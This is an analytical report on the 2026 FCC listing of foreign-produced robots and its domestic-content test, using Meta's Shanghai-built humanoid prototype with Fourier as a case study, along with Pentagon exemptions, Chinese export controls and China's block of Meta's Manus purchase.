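The company's nationality and the place where its engineers designed the robot don't matter. A robot built for Meta in Shanghai would fail even if every part were American. Parts from allied countries count as foreign, so a Japanese reducer counts the same as a Chinese one.

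Suppose two companies each assemble a humanoid in Texas, using the same Chinese actuators. The prices are invented.

| Component | Cost | Robot A: made in | Robot B: made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators | $6,000 | China | China |
| Hands | $4,000 | US | US |
| Onboard computer | $3,500 | Taiwan | US |
| Frame and covers | $2,500 | US | US |
| Battery | $1,500 | US | US |
| Cameras, microphones and screen | $1,500 | US | US |
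| Wiring and small electronics | $1,000 | US | US |
| **Domestic share of $20,000** | | **52.5%** | **70%** |
| **Result in 2026** | | **Fails** | **Passes** |

The difference comes from the computer, which counts as domestic only if it is manufactured in the United States, even if the brand is American. The Nvidia computer in Max would therefore not automatically count. Robot B would fail in 2029 on either reading of the new threshold, because its share is exactly 70% and must be above 70%.

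Because the test measures cost, a robot can score higher without using fewer foreign parts. Robot A could pass if its American parts cost $17,700 instead of $10,500. A maker can also improve its score by finding cheaper Chinese actuators.

The definition of a component matters even more. Buy American rules generally apply to the components that go directly into the finished product, not to the parts inside those components. If the maker of Robot A imported Chinese motors and reducers and built its own actuators from them in Texas for the same $6,000, the actuators could count as American. The domestic share would then be 82.5%, enough to meet even the 2029 requirement. But officials might not accept that bolting a Chinese motor to a Chinese reducer counts as manufacturing an actuator.

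Morgan Lewis says the 65% test generally doesn't apply to commercial off-the-shelf products, although these must still be made in the United States. The term covers products that already sell to the public in substantial quantities. New robots need the exception but have no sales yet, so they would have trouble qualifying. K&L Gates doesn't mention the exception and treats 65% as a strict limit. Morgan Lewis also notes that parts of unknown origin generally count as foreign, so a robot maker needs good records from its suppliers.

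The robot entry doesn't list components separately, so Meta could import Fourier's actuators and assemble a robot in the United States, as long as enough of the other parts were American. That would keep some of the partnership's value, but Meta would lose much of the speed it gained by working inside Fourier's factory.

### Asking the Pentagon for an exemption

A foreign-made robot can still reach American shops with a Conditional Approval. For robots, only the Department of War can grant one, which is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The application has three parts:

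1. The producer describes its ownership, including everyone with a stake of at least 5%, the nationalities of its directors and executives, and any government money or influence.
2. It lists every component with its country of origin, says where the software comes from and who updates it, and explains why it doesn't make the robot in the United States. It also has to identify parts that only one supplier can provide.
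3. It presents a dated plan for American manufacturing, with the number of people it will hire, the factory space it will add in square feet and the money it will invest over one to five years. Someone then has to report progress every quarter.

A company officer must certify that the application is complete and accurate. If the company knowingly misrepresents something important, it loses any approval and can't apply again. Applications close on 1 January 2028, but the department has no deadline for answering them.

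An application for a robot like Max would be difficult for several reasons. Fourier would probably count as the producer, and two investment firms linked to the Shanghai government have invested in it. Fourier would also have to give the Pentagon its parts list, which a Chinese company might refuse to do and Chinese officials might not like. Meta went to Shanghai to get a robot built quickly, but the application requires a plan to build it somewhere else.

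Allen, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices*, expect the applicant's nationality and ownership to be among the main factors in each decision. They also note that in about three months the department had granted 17 approvals for foreign-made internet routers, which are covered by an earlier ban. An exemption is therefore a real possibility.

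The first robots to get a conditional approval were four lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna, on 9 September 2026, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Addition of foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices* (2026) records five updates to the list for approved robots between 18 September and 2 December. These approvals are weak evidence of Meta's chances, because a Swedish lawn mower is a much easier case than a Chinese humanoid with cameras and microphones.

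### Can Max itself enter the United States?

A few units of Max can probably enter the United States for testing, but the rules are not entirely clear. FCC rules let a company import up to 4,000 unauthorized devices of one model for testing or product development. Allen and colleagues write that small batches of prototypes may still be imported under this exemption if nobody markets or sells them. Compliance Gate's *FCC Bans on Imported Robots* describes the same exemption.

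The doubt comes from the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), which the commission adopted six days before the robot listing. It cites a 2022 decision that covered equipment can't use exemptions from the authorization requirement. But it says the import rules, as written, don't distinguish between covered and other equipment, so companies "could conceivably" use those rules to import limited quantities of covered equipment. The FCC calls this a loophole and proposes to allow only 40 units of each covered model for testing and product development, unless one of its officials approves more.

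The proposal makes most sense if the FCC believes small test imports are possible now, and it would keep them possible. Meta seems to have only a few units of Max, well within either limit. A cap of 40 would matter more if Meta wanted a large fleet to record training data. Agibot used 100 robots for that purpose, and Meta would need special permission to run that many of one model in California.

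Meta says the machines are for internal research and that it has no current plan to sell them, which matches the conditions of the FCC exemption. Meta may not have written the statement with the FCC in mind, but a company that wanted to import prototypes would have good reason to describe them this way. Fourier may itself have sold the robots to Meta, which could complicate a claim to the exemption. The sale would be easier to separate from the import if Meta took ownership in Shanghai and then imported the robots for its own tests.

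If Meta showed Max to its employees in California in late August, a finished robot probably entered the United States before the listing or under the testing exemption. The import ban does not apply to units that stay in Shanghai.

### What Meta knew, and when

The rule can't have influenced the choice of Fourier for the first Max, because work had apparently been under way for about two months by 28 July. But Meta could have anticipated a similar rule. The FCC had listed foreign-made drones in December 2025 and foreign-made consumer routers in March 2026, and a robot with cameras, microphones and an internet connection was an obvious candidate to be listed next.

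Max 2 reveals more about Meta's thinking because the companies began it in September, when the ban was already in force. Meta evidently thought a second prototype was worth having even if it could never sell a Shanghai-built version in the United States. It may expect to move production later or win an exemption, or it may be too early for anyone at Meta to worry about sales.

The 2028 deadline could become a problem for Meta, which is in no hurry. As of early December 2026, Meta and Fourier have just under 13 months to apply, and they would need to list the components of a robot whose design may not be settled by then. If they miss the deadline, a consumer version would have to pass the domestic-content test to be sold in the United States, unless the government changes the rule.

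### Arguments about the ban

Supporters of the ban want to act before foreign robots become common. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* compares them with foreign telecoms equipment, which became deeply embedded in communications networks before Washington restricted it. It also welcomes the ban as industrial policy, because it gives American robot makers a protected market in which they "can finally compete". The government argues that the country increasingly depends on advanced robots for manufacturing and military strength and must therefore be able to make them, according to Engadget's *The US is banning foreign-made humanoid robots and power inverters*.

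The supply argument is stronger. China already makes most of the world's humanoids, and American companies struggle to compete with its prices. A protected market gives investors a reason to fund American actuator factories that would otherwise lose to cheaper Chinese ones. If those factories are slow to appear, protection could also leave American buyers with worse, more expensive robots for years.

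The rule is poorly targeted as a response to the security incidents. Attackers usually get into networked machines through software flaws, but the domestic-content test doesn't consider who wrote the software. A robot built in Texas could pass with insecure code from anywhere in the world, while a well-secured German robot would fail. The Pentagon does ask about software, but only when someone applies for an exemption. The rule also lets shops keep selling authorized models, which could include some of those in the cited incidents.

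Sidley contrasts the robot rule, which applies to every country and took effect at once, with the Commerce Department's rule on connected cars, which applies only to vehicles with links to China or Russia and phases in over several model years. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that the robot rule is nevertheless "widely understood to target technology produced in China". If so, the rule is broader than its target, since even a European company that has never bought a Chinese part has to apply to the Pentagon.

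The limits hurt robotics researchers mainly by restricting their access to new hardware. American laboratories that rely on cheap Unitree humanoids can keep the ones they have and buy more of any authorized model, but they may not be able to buy its successor. The testing exemption helps them little because it is meant for machines that nobody sells, and universities normally buy their robots. Over a few years, laboratories in Shanghai or Zurich could have better robots than those in California.

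Robot companies have a different problem because many of the parts they need come from China. Even if the robotics company Anvil finds the suppliers it wants in Taiwan, Korea and Japan, their parts will also count as foreign. K&L Gates adds that earlier listings led to backlogs of applications, which can keep a company from selling or updating a product for months. A start-up with one robot may run out of money during a delay that a large company can survive.

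Liu and Tao quote Chinese experts who call decoupling in robotics "unrealistic". The experts have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Max is a fair example of what they mean, because Meta, one of the world's richest companies, found it easier to build a robot in Shanghai than in the United States.

### China's block on the Manus purchase

The Chinese government had imposed its own limits on Meta that spring. In December 2025, Meta announced that it would buy Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and programming. Chinese entrepreneurs founded the company, which moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025.

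In January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the purchase of Manus complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology exports and overseas investment. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw from it, although Manus had moved to Singapore.

Hiring Fourier to build a prototype is a much smaller step than buying a company. An acquisition gives the buyer the staff, the patents and everything the company makes afterwards, so Meta would have permanently brought a team with Chinese roots into an American company. Under a contract, Fourier's engineers stay in Shanghai, its shareholders keep their shares, and the company can apply what it learns to its own robots if the terms allow. From Beijing's point of view, a rich foreign customer is paying a Chinese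 manufacturer and teaching it what a household robot needs, which is close to what Chinese industrial policy tries to achieve.

China reviews foreign investments on security grounds, but a contract for a few prototypes involves no investment in Fourier, so an official would have to find another rule to stop the project. Meta would also lose less if Beijing ended the work, because it would still have its prototypes, its recordings and whatever its own engineers had learned.

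Meta gives up control in return. It can't stop Fourier from working for Amazon unless the contract prohibits it, and it can't keep Fourier's best engineers from leaving.

Meta may have chosen a contract because of Manus, since the block came only weeks before work on Max seems to have begun, but nobody has reported this. Meta kept buying robotics companies, but its next known purchase, Assured Robot Intelligence on 1 May, was in San Diego. That fits a policy of buying companies in America and hiring contractors in China, though a single purchase is weak evidence. Meta would also have had little reason to buy all of Fourier, with its hospital machines and impatient investors, just to get a few robots.

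### Chinese export rules

Chinese export law still applies to technology exported under a contract. The Ministry of Commerce keeps a catalogue of technologies that are either banned from export or restricted, meaning that companies need a licence to export them. In 2020 it added AI interface technologies, including speech recognition and microphone arrays, to the restricted category. Max has to recognise voices from five metres away, which very likely requires a microphone array.

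Chinese rules on technology exports cover transfers of know-how, such as handing over designs or providing technical services, which are distinct from exporting a finished robot. Fourier might have needed a licence if it designed the microphone system and gave Meta the drawings and source code. If Meta wrote the speech software itself, the most sensitive part was not Chinese technology. No account of the project mentions a licence, and whether one was needed depends partly on who owns the design, which is unknown.

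China's export controls on magnets are a more practical concern. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for several rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Some of these metals help magnets keep their strength in hot motors, such as those in a robot's joints. Elon Musk said that month that the restrictions were affecting Tesla's Optimus, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not be put to military use.

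Building in Shanghai largely avoids this problem, because a Chinese motor maker can buy magnets domestically. The export licensing rules were aimed at the materials and magnets, not finished robots. This is a sensible reason to build a prototype in China, but it is not among Lucia's five reasons.

China's export licensing of magnets also makes a later move to the United States harder. Meta might want its actuators made there to pass the American content test. If it made the motors there too, the factory would need magnets, their most important material, either from China under an export licence or from one of the few suppliers elsewhere.

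### Reactions in Congress

No member of Congress is known to have responded publicly to the Fourier project in the five weeks after The Information reported it, but Chinese humanoids were already under discussion in Washington. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), the House of Representatives passed a defence bill on 22 July 2026 that includes the GUARD Act, which would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids produced by foreign adversaries, including China.

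The proposal would fill a gap in the FCC's rule, which doesn't restrict federal purchases. It applies only to what the Pentagon buys, so it would not stop Meta from working with Fourier. It also would not cover Meta's headset work with the defence company Anduril, unless the partners started supplying humanoids.
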